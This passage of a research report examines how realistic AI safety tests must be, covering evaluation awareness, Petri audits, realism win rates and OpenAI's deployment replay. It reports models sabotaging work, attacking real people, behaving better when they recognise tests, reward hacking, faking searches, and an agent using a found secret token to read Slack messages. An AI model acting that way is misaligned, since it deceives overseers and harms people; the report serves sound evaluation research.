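Within each row, the results differ by at most 7.5 points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 60 or fewer runs in each environment. The correlation across the six rows is 0.97, but it falls to 0.78 without model B's near-perfect results on Singapore's scenarios. These are correlations between averages, so they do not show whether an agent fails in the same scenarios in both environments.

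The comparison also does not isolate the effect of fidelity, because the institutes used different agent software, different limits on episode length and different ways of consulting the simulated user. Both also relied on local copies for many tools. In South Korea's environment, 5% to 19% of the safety criteria did not apply because the agent never took the relevant step, compared with 0% to 3% in Singapore's. This could mean agents got stuck more often with live tools, as they did in *OpenAgentSafety*, but Singapore also excluded 17 unfinished runs from its figures.

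Fully safe runs were 2.7 points less common on average in South Korea's environment. This slightly favours the pattern that Li and colleagues found across benchmarks, where more realistic environments had more unsafe behaviour, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

A cleaner test would change only the tools and keep the agent, the simulated user and the scoring the same. It would also need many more scenarios. If 12 paired scenarios showed a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.83. With 100 scenarios, it would run from 0.34 to 0.63.

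## Does a more realistic test change how a language-model agent behaves?

A language-model agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, unlike a driving system, which responds to its sensor data in the same way on real and simulated roads. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The agent's training text includes a great deal about AI safety tests, and it can notice signs of one, such as oddly tidy company files or a password in plain view. It might then follow rules that it would break in real use, or break rules because it believes that nobody can get hurt.

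Details unrelated to the task can therefore matter. Invented weather data was harmless in the earlier test of tool selection, but if the data is so implausible that the agent can tell it is being tested, everything the agent does afterwards can be affected.

Suppose the agent recognises a share a of the test episodes, and fails at a rate f_T in those and f_D in the others. If f_D is also its failure rate in deployment, the bias is

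measured rate − deployment rate = a × (f_T − f_D)

Running more episodes does not correct the bias that arises when an agent behaves differently in tests it recognises. If an agent fails 5% of the time in deployment and 1% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 1.8%. After 10,000 episodes, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.1%, well below the true 5%. Paired runs in a more accurate environment remove this bias only if the agent does not recognise that environment as a test too.

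*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes a general argument that if anything in an episode reveals that it is a test, two agents can behave identically in every test and differently in deployment, and no finite number of test episodes can tell them apart. The paper also derives an upper limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment, based on how much information the agent has about which of the two it is in. An agent with no such information cannot treat them differently, but an agent that has it may still behave the same in both.

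### Stated suspicion and changed behaviour

Models differ widely in how often they say they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of its runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in five, and each model from other companies in at most two. These counts don't measure how often suspicion changed a model's behavior.

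Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores how strongly awareness of a test is linked to something the model did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high enough to connect awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

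Comparing runs in which a model voices suspicion of being tested with runs in which it does not gives weak evidence about whether realism changes behavior. In the simulated laboratory that Lynch and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 44 points either side. What a model writes about tests may also be a poor guide to what it does. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* found, in 32,000 runs of six models, that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than test awareness in the written reasoning did, though this too is only a correlation.

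An experiment that changes what the agent believes gives better evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested agents in a honeypot, a scenario that offers a tempting chance to misbehave, with and without a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A tester comparing the two versions would find a gap of 23 points without the sentence and 46 points with it, so a change in awareness from one model to the next can look like a change in safety.

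peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Telling an agent about a test is also not the same as making the test more realistic. Fable 5.2 may already have recognised some of the honeypots without the sentence, in which case its cheating rate in an unrecognised episode would be above 34%. Across a wider set of honeypots it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, but peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often elsewhere.

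An agent can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated therefore does not fully explain the attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence.

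### How Petri runs an audit

Most experiments on realism use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has since handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An audit involves three language models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. The auditor receives a seed instruction, which briefly describes the situation and the behaviour to look for. It writes the target's background instructions, then plays the user and makes up the replies to the target's tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point and try something else, so one audit may contain several branches. When the episode is over, the judge reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

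Petri is a cheap environment with imitated tools, so making it more realistic means improving what the auditor writes. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also added more concrete background to the seed instructions. Together, the two changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone.

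Most of the ten models tested misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic found this was likely because the more realistic audits put the opportunity to misbehave later in the episode, among mundane material, and some models missed it. A more realistic test can therefore lower the failure rate by making the opportunity harder to find, regardless of whether the model suspects it is being tested.

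### Measuring realism

Counting suspicious remarks misses any awareness that the model does not write down. Asking a model to rate a transcript's realism can also mislead, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real programming sessions as tests. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) therefore uses paired comparisons. A judge model reads one audit transcript and one from real use, knowing that one of them is a test, and ranks them by realism. The judge repeats this with 25 or 30 real transcripts, and the realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it ranks the audit as more realistic. A rate of 50% means the judge cannot tell the audit from real use.

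The win rate limits how much behaviour could differ. If w is the win rate against a perfect judge, the failure rates in the test and in deployment can differ by at most

1 − 2w

With a win rate of 5%, the limit is 90 points. With 33%, it is 34 points, which is still useless for a failure rate of 1%. The win rate would have to reach 49.5% to guarantee an error of no more than one point. These limits are too optimistic, because a real judge is easier to fool than a perfect one. A low win rate means that the measure can't rule out a difference in how the agent behaves in tests, but it doesn't show that there is one.

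The result also depends on which model is the judge and which real transcripts the audits are compared with. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked ordinary Petri audits as the real transcript 66% of the time, while the more capable Opus 4.7 did so 3% of the time. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. A judge could therefore pick a perfectly realistic audit about a harmful request as real well below 50% of the time when comparing it with ordinary programming sessions.

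### Real instructions, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (the background instructions that developers write for a model), tool definitions and codebases. They tested the library on five scenarios about reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended work). In each, the target had to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Sonnet 4.5 acted as the auditor, the target and the judge. With the library, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the judge flagged the audit as looking too clean much less often. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

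That is much weaker than a finding of no effect. Each version of the audit ran ten times in each of five scenarios, or 50 times in all. If the target had hacked in 20% of the ordinary audits, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 45%. Even if both observed rates had been 20%, the 95% interval for the difference would have extended about 16 percentage points either way. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 independent audits of each version. All five scenarios also involve the same temptation, so the result may not apply to other kinds of failure.

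When the researchers repeated the experiment with Sonnet 3.7, an older model that often hacks, the rate rose slightly in the more realistic audits, with wide error bars. They also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in. In that case, a win rate of 33% could be too low to reveal an effect.

### Buying realism with compute

A library of real material takes effort mainly to set up. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method, critique refinement, that uses extra compute in every episode to make it more realistic. The auditor drafts its next message, and a copy of the target criticises the draft's realism. The auditor then revises the message, and another copy of the target chooses the more realistic version. The main experiment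 used two rounds of revision on each of four parallel drafts, followed by a knockout between the four resulting versions. Counting these steps gives 31 model calls per message instead of one.

To test another use for this compute, the researchers gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. Refining one audit therefore takes as many extra turns as nearly seven more ordinary audits. The table shows the gain in win rate divided by that number, and the last column shows how the judge's score for misbehaviour changed.

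| Target | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, refined audit | Gain per ordinary audit given up | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 2.3 points | Higher |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.7 points | Higher |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.7 points | Lower |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | No matched run | Higher |

These gains could be off by up to about half, because the spending did not match exactly. The longer audits cost 59% to 81% as much as the refined ones, or 110% to 130% after adjusting for the reuse of text the models had already processed.

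Later rounds of revision also add less. In another version of the method, four rounds raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 12% to 29%, or about four points per round. Eleven rounds, on a larger set of scenarios, raised it to 35%, or less than one point per additional round. Generating parallel drafts without revising them barely helped.

Refinement is worth its cost only if it removes enough bias. A budget for 150 refined audits would cover about 1,175 ordinary ones. At a failure rate of 10%, the error due to chance would be about 2.4 percentage points with the refined audits and 0.9 with the ordinary ones. To give the better estimate, refinement would have to remove at least 2.3 percentage points of bias, and more if some bias remained.

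The extra turns worked better than refinement for finding failures. With all three targets that Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this way, the worst branch of a long audit contained more concerning behaviour than the refined audit did. Part of this advantage comes from picking the worst of five to nine branches, which is reasonable in a search for failures but would badly distort an estimate of the failure rate. Long audits also drifted away from the seed instruction. Among branches that stayed close to it, the worst scored almost the same as the refined audit for Sonnet 4.6, at 0.36 and 0.35 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. The long audits did not match refinement on realism either. With Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for refinement in the same comparison.

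The changes in misbehaviour are hard to attribute to awareness, because refinement also changed what happened in the audits. Requests became less blunt and built up more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work, but refused them when the auditor made them openly. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing and couldn't reach anyone in charge. The refined audits did not create that situation, so this behaviour disappeared. The refined audits of GPT-5.5 also followed their instructions less closely, with the score for this falling from 0.88 to 0.73.

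### Running the audit inside a real coding tool

Ahlqvist and colleagues also built DISH, which runs the target inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. This software, often called a scaffold, supplies the real instructions, tool definitions and automatic reminders. The auditor still plays the user and makes up the tools' output.

On 12 programming scenarios and 12 reworded versions, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. Three other models gained only one or two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Adding four rounds of critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

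DISH alone did not reduce stated awareness, even where it raised the win rate. With refinement added, Opus 4.7's awareness score fell from 0.31 to 0.01, but the judge could still easily pick out its audits. An evaluator who relied on the awareness score alone would wrongly conclude that the audits had become hard to pick out.

### Why realistic messages are not enough

Making single messages more realistic does not necessarily make the whole transcript more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve the simulated user's messages. The researchers showed a language model many real messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had it write messages for the auditor to send. They ran ten audits on each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.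 The win rate for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, close to the point where the judge could not tell the difference, but the win rate for whole transcripts did not improve.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in only 7% of cases with the new messages, down from 21%. But it still often cited the harmful subject, or a conversation that escalated too neatly towards the behaviour under test. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it also tended to cite the harmful subject, but rarely neat escalation. The researchers therefore suggest working on the structure of the conversation, since a harmful subject looks suspicious even in real use and better writing can't change that.

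Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a scenario where the target learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it. Adding real instructions and code left the win rate near 0%. Making the scenario more plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material as well raised it only to 19.3%. Anthropic distinguishes task-driven cues like these from environment-driven ones, such as inconsistent tool replies. Evaluators can fix environment-driven cues without changing the purpose of the test, but they can't remove the shutdown from a test of whether an agent resists it.

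The environment would still be a problem if every task were ordinary. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the opening messages of 50 real programming sessions and compared each audit with the session it came from. Even with the same task, neither DISH nor refinement alone raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

### Is realism a precondition or one more source of bias?

If valid results require realism, an evaluator should spend on it before buying more episodes. The main argument for this is that nobody can see the bias in the test results. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that tools for reading a model's internal activity showed Anthropic's Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% also shows the effect can be large. The argument is strongest for an agent that deliberately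 hides its faults, because a thousand clean episodes would then show only that it recognises tests.

The opposing view is that awareness of being tested is one of many sources of bias, and that evaluators should spend part of their budget on reducing it only where they can show that it changes the result. Most models in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* misbehaved about as often after the realism improvements, and Kissane and colleagues found no significant change. Where rates did change, some rose and others fell. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a similar auditing tool for Google's Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. In that case, the less realistic test would have overstated the danger.

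The null results are weak support for this view, because nearly all the improved audits were still easy to recognise as tests. But the large effect in Fable 5.2 comes from one scenario in which the test was explicitly announced, and the same announcement hardly changed Fable 5.1's behaviour. The evidence so far supports measuring the effect separately for each agent and kind of failure. A developer should not assume that a small effect in one model will remain small in the next.

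A better experiment would vary realism separately from the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* provides a method for doing this when evaluators have access to a model's internals. The researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with test awareness, then strengthened or weakened them while the model worked. This significantly changed the models' safety behaviour, and the effect differed between models. An evaluator could run the same scenarios in a cheap environment and a realistic one, with and without weakening this activity. The table gives invented failure rates for three possible results.

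| Explanation | Cheap | Cheap, awareness weakened | Realistic | Realistic, awareness weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves better when it recognises the test | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The upgrade changes something else, such as the opportunity to fail | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Realism does not matter for this failure | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 independent episodes in each column. Showing that weakening awareness closes the gap between the two environments would take roughly twice as many. The opportunity to misbehave would have to be equally visible in both environments, or the experiment would repeat the problem Anthropic found with its subtler honeypots. The evaluator should also apply random disturbances of the same strength to the model's internal activity, to check whether disturbance alone causes failures.

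A null result would be more informative if the experiment included a model trained to misbehave only outside tests. If the realistic environment failed to expose that model's known fault, its failure to reveal anything new about the other models would be unsurprising. Outside evaluators usually cannot alter a commercial model's internal activity, but they could add or remove a sentence announcing the test, as peralice did, and replay real users' conversations as the more realistic environment.

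## Can replaying real use supply both realism and coverage?

Conversations that users had with one AI model can serve as test scenarios for the next. Testers don't have to make them plausible, because they really happened, and a random sample contains each kind of request about as often as users make it. OpenAI has turned this idea into a method called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the method's forecasts with how three models in the GPT-5 series behaved after release.

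### From an old conversation to a forecast

The developer randomly samples user messages from recent conversations with the current model and keeps everything that came before each message. For example, a user might have discussed a trip with the model and then asked it to look up train times. The developer deletes the current model's answer to that request and everything after it, and the new model writes its own answer.

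A separate model then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer has not been tracking. The developer settles on a grading instruction for each kind, whether already tracked or newly found, and a model applies these instructions to every answer. In the train example, one grader would check whether the new model claimed to have looked up the times without doing so. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecasts were.

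The logs reduce the cost of writing a scenario almost to zero, so there is little reason to repeat one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, mentions a one-time infrastructure cost but does not give the amount. Much of the running cost may come from grading. If each answer needs a separate grading call for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 200,000 replayed answers require four million calls.

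The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were unsafe or prohibited responses, such as hateful content, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

GPT-5.4 was the strictest test because the researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before its release. They later improved the method and revised the forecasts, but before looking at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

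### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The median calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone is nearly the same, at 1.47.

A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well. Its median error was 1.53, and the researchers' own statistical test found no overall advantage for replay. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't use this difference to choose between the two forecasts, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

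Replay was better than OpenAI's existing tests at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Those tests use difficult prompts taken from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. The table covers nine kinds of prohibited content across three releases.

| Size of the real change | Cases | Replay predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
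| Factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

OpenAI's figure of 92% comes from 12 correct predictions out of 13. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to those prompts, so the test could not show a change. When the researchers included the behaviours that the difficult prompts do not cover, replay predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

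For GPT-5.4, replay also estimated the rate more accurately than the difficult prompts did for six of the nine kinds of content. The researchers corrected two mistakes in their analysis after seeing the results, and they caution against treating this advantage as confirmed.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference beyond chance between the replayed answers and the real ones must come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it introduced, the largest error for any behaviour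 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate the answers differed from the software that serves users, and say they have since fixed this.

A developer can run the same check before release with the old model. For harassment, replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the ratio of those two rates gives 54.4, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4. Across the nine kinds of prohibited content, this correction would have lowered the median error from 1.5 to 1.25 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.9 to 1.7 for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 1.4 to 1.5 for GPT-5.1, so the environment's bias is only partly stable from one model to the next.

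### Can models recognise a replay?

To check whether replays look like tests, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify them. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

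The researchers also looked for signs of awareness of being tested in the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned being in a safety test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of conventional safety tests.

Replayed conversations closely match real ones partly because only the last answer in each transcript is new, and in this experiment the same model wrote both the original answer and its replacement. A replayed agent transcript is easier to tell from a real one, because the replay also has to supply new replies from the agent's tools.

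### Replaying the work of a coding agent

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request, and many of these calls depend on files or online services that have changed since the original session. OpenAI researchers tested replay on about 120,000 employee sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent, choosing sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code. GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4 at the last request, and another language model simulated the tools.

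This tool simulator had much more to work with than the ones in earlier agent tests:

- It could read the original session, so that the same tool call got the same reply, including any temporary service failure.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands that did not need a network connection and return the real output.
- It could search a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions.
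- It had read-only access to online services, which let it check what a request would probably have returned.

A judge model then compared the real and simulated endings of each session. The realism win rate rose from 11.6% without the extra information and abilities to 49.5% with all of them. Each addition also helped on its own. Over eight rounds, the researchers improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn, so the simulator was tested against a judge that was also improving. But both ran on GPT-5.4, and a more capable judge might detect faults that GPT-5.4 misses.

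Another result is more relevant to estimating a failure rate. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the original ones. OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error.

OpenAI has since used the method to assess new models before release. In its safety report for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 recorded Codex tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 69%.

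One of the flagged cases shows how replay can find failures that a scenario writer might not think of. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, a task that nobody had designed to tempt an agent into misusing a password or token. Astra searched a running service's settings, found a secret access token, and used the token to read Slack messages as that service.

The replays of Astra were less convincing than those in the earlier study. The judge picked them as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so Astra's higher rate may reflect the model as well as the simulation. Excluding every task in which Astra or Sol voiced such awareness changed the comparison little, and Astra still received 57% fewer serious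 flags than Sol.

By the earlier formula, a win rate of 42.6% means that behaviour in the replay and in real use could differ by up to about 15 percentage points, far more than Astra's measured rate of serious misbehaviour (0.063%). Comparing the replays with Astra's own sessions after release would be a much stronger check.

### What outside evaluators can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to publication in return for free access to older versions of ChatGPT. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models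 would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

Outside evaluators also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. The average error for deception and similar behaviours was a factor of 2.5 when the graders could see the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations were with much older models. A replay can therefore expose a new model's faults even when the original conversation shows no trace of them.

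WildChat is much less useful for testing agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. But they also give an average error of only 3.6 across the eight behaviours that include those six, so the two figures can't be on the same scale. Larger errors for the six behaviours are plausible, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

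Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare developers. They replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag apparent misalignment. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool that simulates high-stakes situations, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. This agreement is surprising because the WildChat conversations are ordinary ones. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also affects high-stakes behaviour, or that common faults, such as agreeing too readily with users, may largely determine Petri's overall scores. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious failures.

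### What the logs leave out

OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases of a behaviour that occurs at that rate. By the rule of three, finding no cases in such a sample rules out only rates above about 1 in 67,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would almost certainly be missed by a replay of that size, but would happen ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million messages daily. OpenAI suggests a form of importance sampling for such failures, which would help only if some recorded conversations can trigger them.

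The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet identified. The researchers searched 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds, but this could rule them out only at rates above about 1 in 35,000. That limit also assumes the search notices anything that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is one fairly common behaviour, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which the search would have found before release.

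The older model also shapes the conversations. If it often loses track of long tasks, users learn to give it short ones, so a replay doesn't show how the new model handles long tasks. The effect was modest between neighbouring GPT-5 models, where the change in conversations caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns against assuming the same when a new model can do substantially more. For example, if an office assistant gains the ability to make payments, the older logs contain no payments to test it on. Use also changes over time, and the researchers think the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts than the long period they used.

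Replay becomes less faithful as the new agent departs from the recorded session. The tool simulator can copy the original reply if the agent repeats its predecessor's call, but if the agent does something new, such as deleting a shared folder, the simulator has to predict the result from less recorded information. Replays are therefore likely to be least accurate for new behaviour, which developers most need to see.

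Driving simulators that replay recorded traffic have a similar problem. If the new car brakes earlier than the original did, a recorded car behind it may keep to its recorded path and hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Only the more expensive of Luo and colleagues' two driving simulations avoided this. OpenAI avoids much of the problem in conversations by stopping after one answer, before the user would have to react. It found no meaningful improvement when it tried simulating more turns. But testing a single answer cannot reveal a failure that builds up over several exchanges, unless the recorded conversation with the older model already includes most of them.

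Privacy rules also limit what a replay covers. The main study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after software had removed identifying details. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and so lost much of the material most relevant to an office assistant. Removing identifying details may also distort the results. In its safety report for GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspects that the removal led graders to wrongly flag some answers as containing invented facts.

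Comparing forecasts with real use does not reveal errors that the graders make in both. If a grader misses half of a model's false claims both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. A change in how much a model's written reasoning reveals can also look like a change in behaviour. The monitor in the Codex comparison relied on this reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Some of the 53% reduction in serious flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

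## How would an evaluator plan the budget step by step?

Suppose a company has $50,000 to test an office assistant that writes and sends emails to clients. An employee currently approves every email, and the company wants to know whether it can drop this check. All figures in this example are illustrative.

### The decision and the rate that would change it

The evaluator first defines the failure, here an email that gives confidential records to someone who should not have them. The evaluator then finds the failure rate that would change the company's decision about whether staff must approve each email. If approving an email costs $2 in staff time and an average leak costs $100, the check is worth keeping when more than 2% of emails would leak records. The test therefore has to show whether the rate is below 2%. Distinguishing 0.5% from 1% would cost more and lead to the same decision.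 The company also agrees in advance to keep the check if the result is unclear.

### The features behind the failure

For each feature of the real system, the evaluator asks whether leaving it out could let the assistant pass a test when it would have leaked in the real system. The look of the mail program doesn't matter, because the assistant works through software tools and never sees a screen. Five other features do matter, and the company can include some of them in a simple mock service and all of them in a copy of its own system.

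| Feature | Mock service | Copy of the system |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar names | Yes | Yes |
| Clients who press for more information | Simulated | Simulated |
| Old files with the wrong access settings | No | Yes |
| Searches that return near matches | No | Yes |
| Messages that arrive during the task | No | Yes |

A leak that starts with one of the last three features cannot occur in the mock service. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office and professional tasks, shows roughly how much work such features require. Its developers built their own versions of 31 web services, made names, dates and amounts agree across them, and sent the agent new messages in the middle of some tasks. Two people then completed each task to check that it was possible and fairly scored, and the developers ran several AI agents on it to find loopholes in the scoring.

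### What fifty paired runs can reveal

A run costs $1 in the mock service and $20 in the copy, so a pilot of 50 random scenarios in both costs $1,050. If the assistant leaks data in 1% of tasks, there is about a 60% chance that 50 runs will contain no leak. In that case, pass-or-fail results would provide almost no information about how well the two environments agree.

The pilot therefore needs a graded score. The assistant could get 0 if it never opens a confidential file, 1 if it opens one, 2 if it copies from the file into a draft, 3 if it addresses that draft to the wrong person, and 4 if it sends the email. Graded scores can capture much that a final verdict misses. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tested on long computing tasks averaged 0.22 when they got credit only for finishing and 0.65 when they also got credit for progress. A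 safety score has to measure progress towards harm rather than towards completing the task.

If the graded scores have a correlation of 0.7 across 50 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82. By the earlier allocation formula, using both environments would reduce the variance of the average score by 6% at a correlation of 0.52 and by 43% at 0.82. This uncertainty hardly affects how to divide the runs, because the best split for 0.7 loses only about two percentage points of the possible reduction at either end. With 200 pairs, the interval would narrow to between 0.62 and 0.76, but the extra $3,150 would be better spent on the main test.

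The correlation between pass-or-fail results is probably lower than 0.7, so the graded score is mainly useful for identifying a mock service that is not worth using. With a correlation below about 0.43, combining the environments would not improve even the estimate of the average score.

A pilot of this size is too small to measure the mock service's bias. If the leak rate is 3% in the mock service and 2% in the copy, and the mock service catches four fifths of the real leaks, the evaluator would need about 1,400 pairs to detect the difference reliably. Those pairs would cost $29,400, more than the company has left after building the two environments.

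Reading the 100 transcripts is at least as useful as calculating the correlation. It shows how many runs reached a point where a leak was possible, whether the mock service rejected valid requests, and whether the grader made mistakes. The pilot also gives a first estimate of the cost per run, though *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that costs measured on a sample of tasks may not match those of the full benchmark.

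### Dividing the money

Leaks are rare, so the evaluator uses the mock service to choose which scenarios to run in the copy. The evaluator picks every scenario that produced a leak in the mock service and a random sample of the scenarios that passed.

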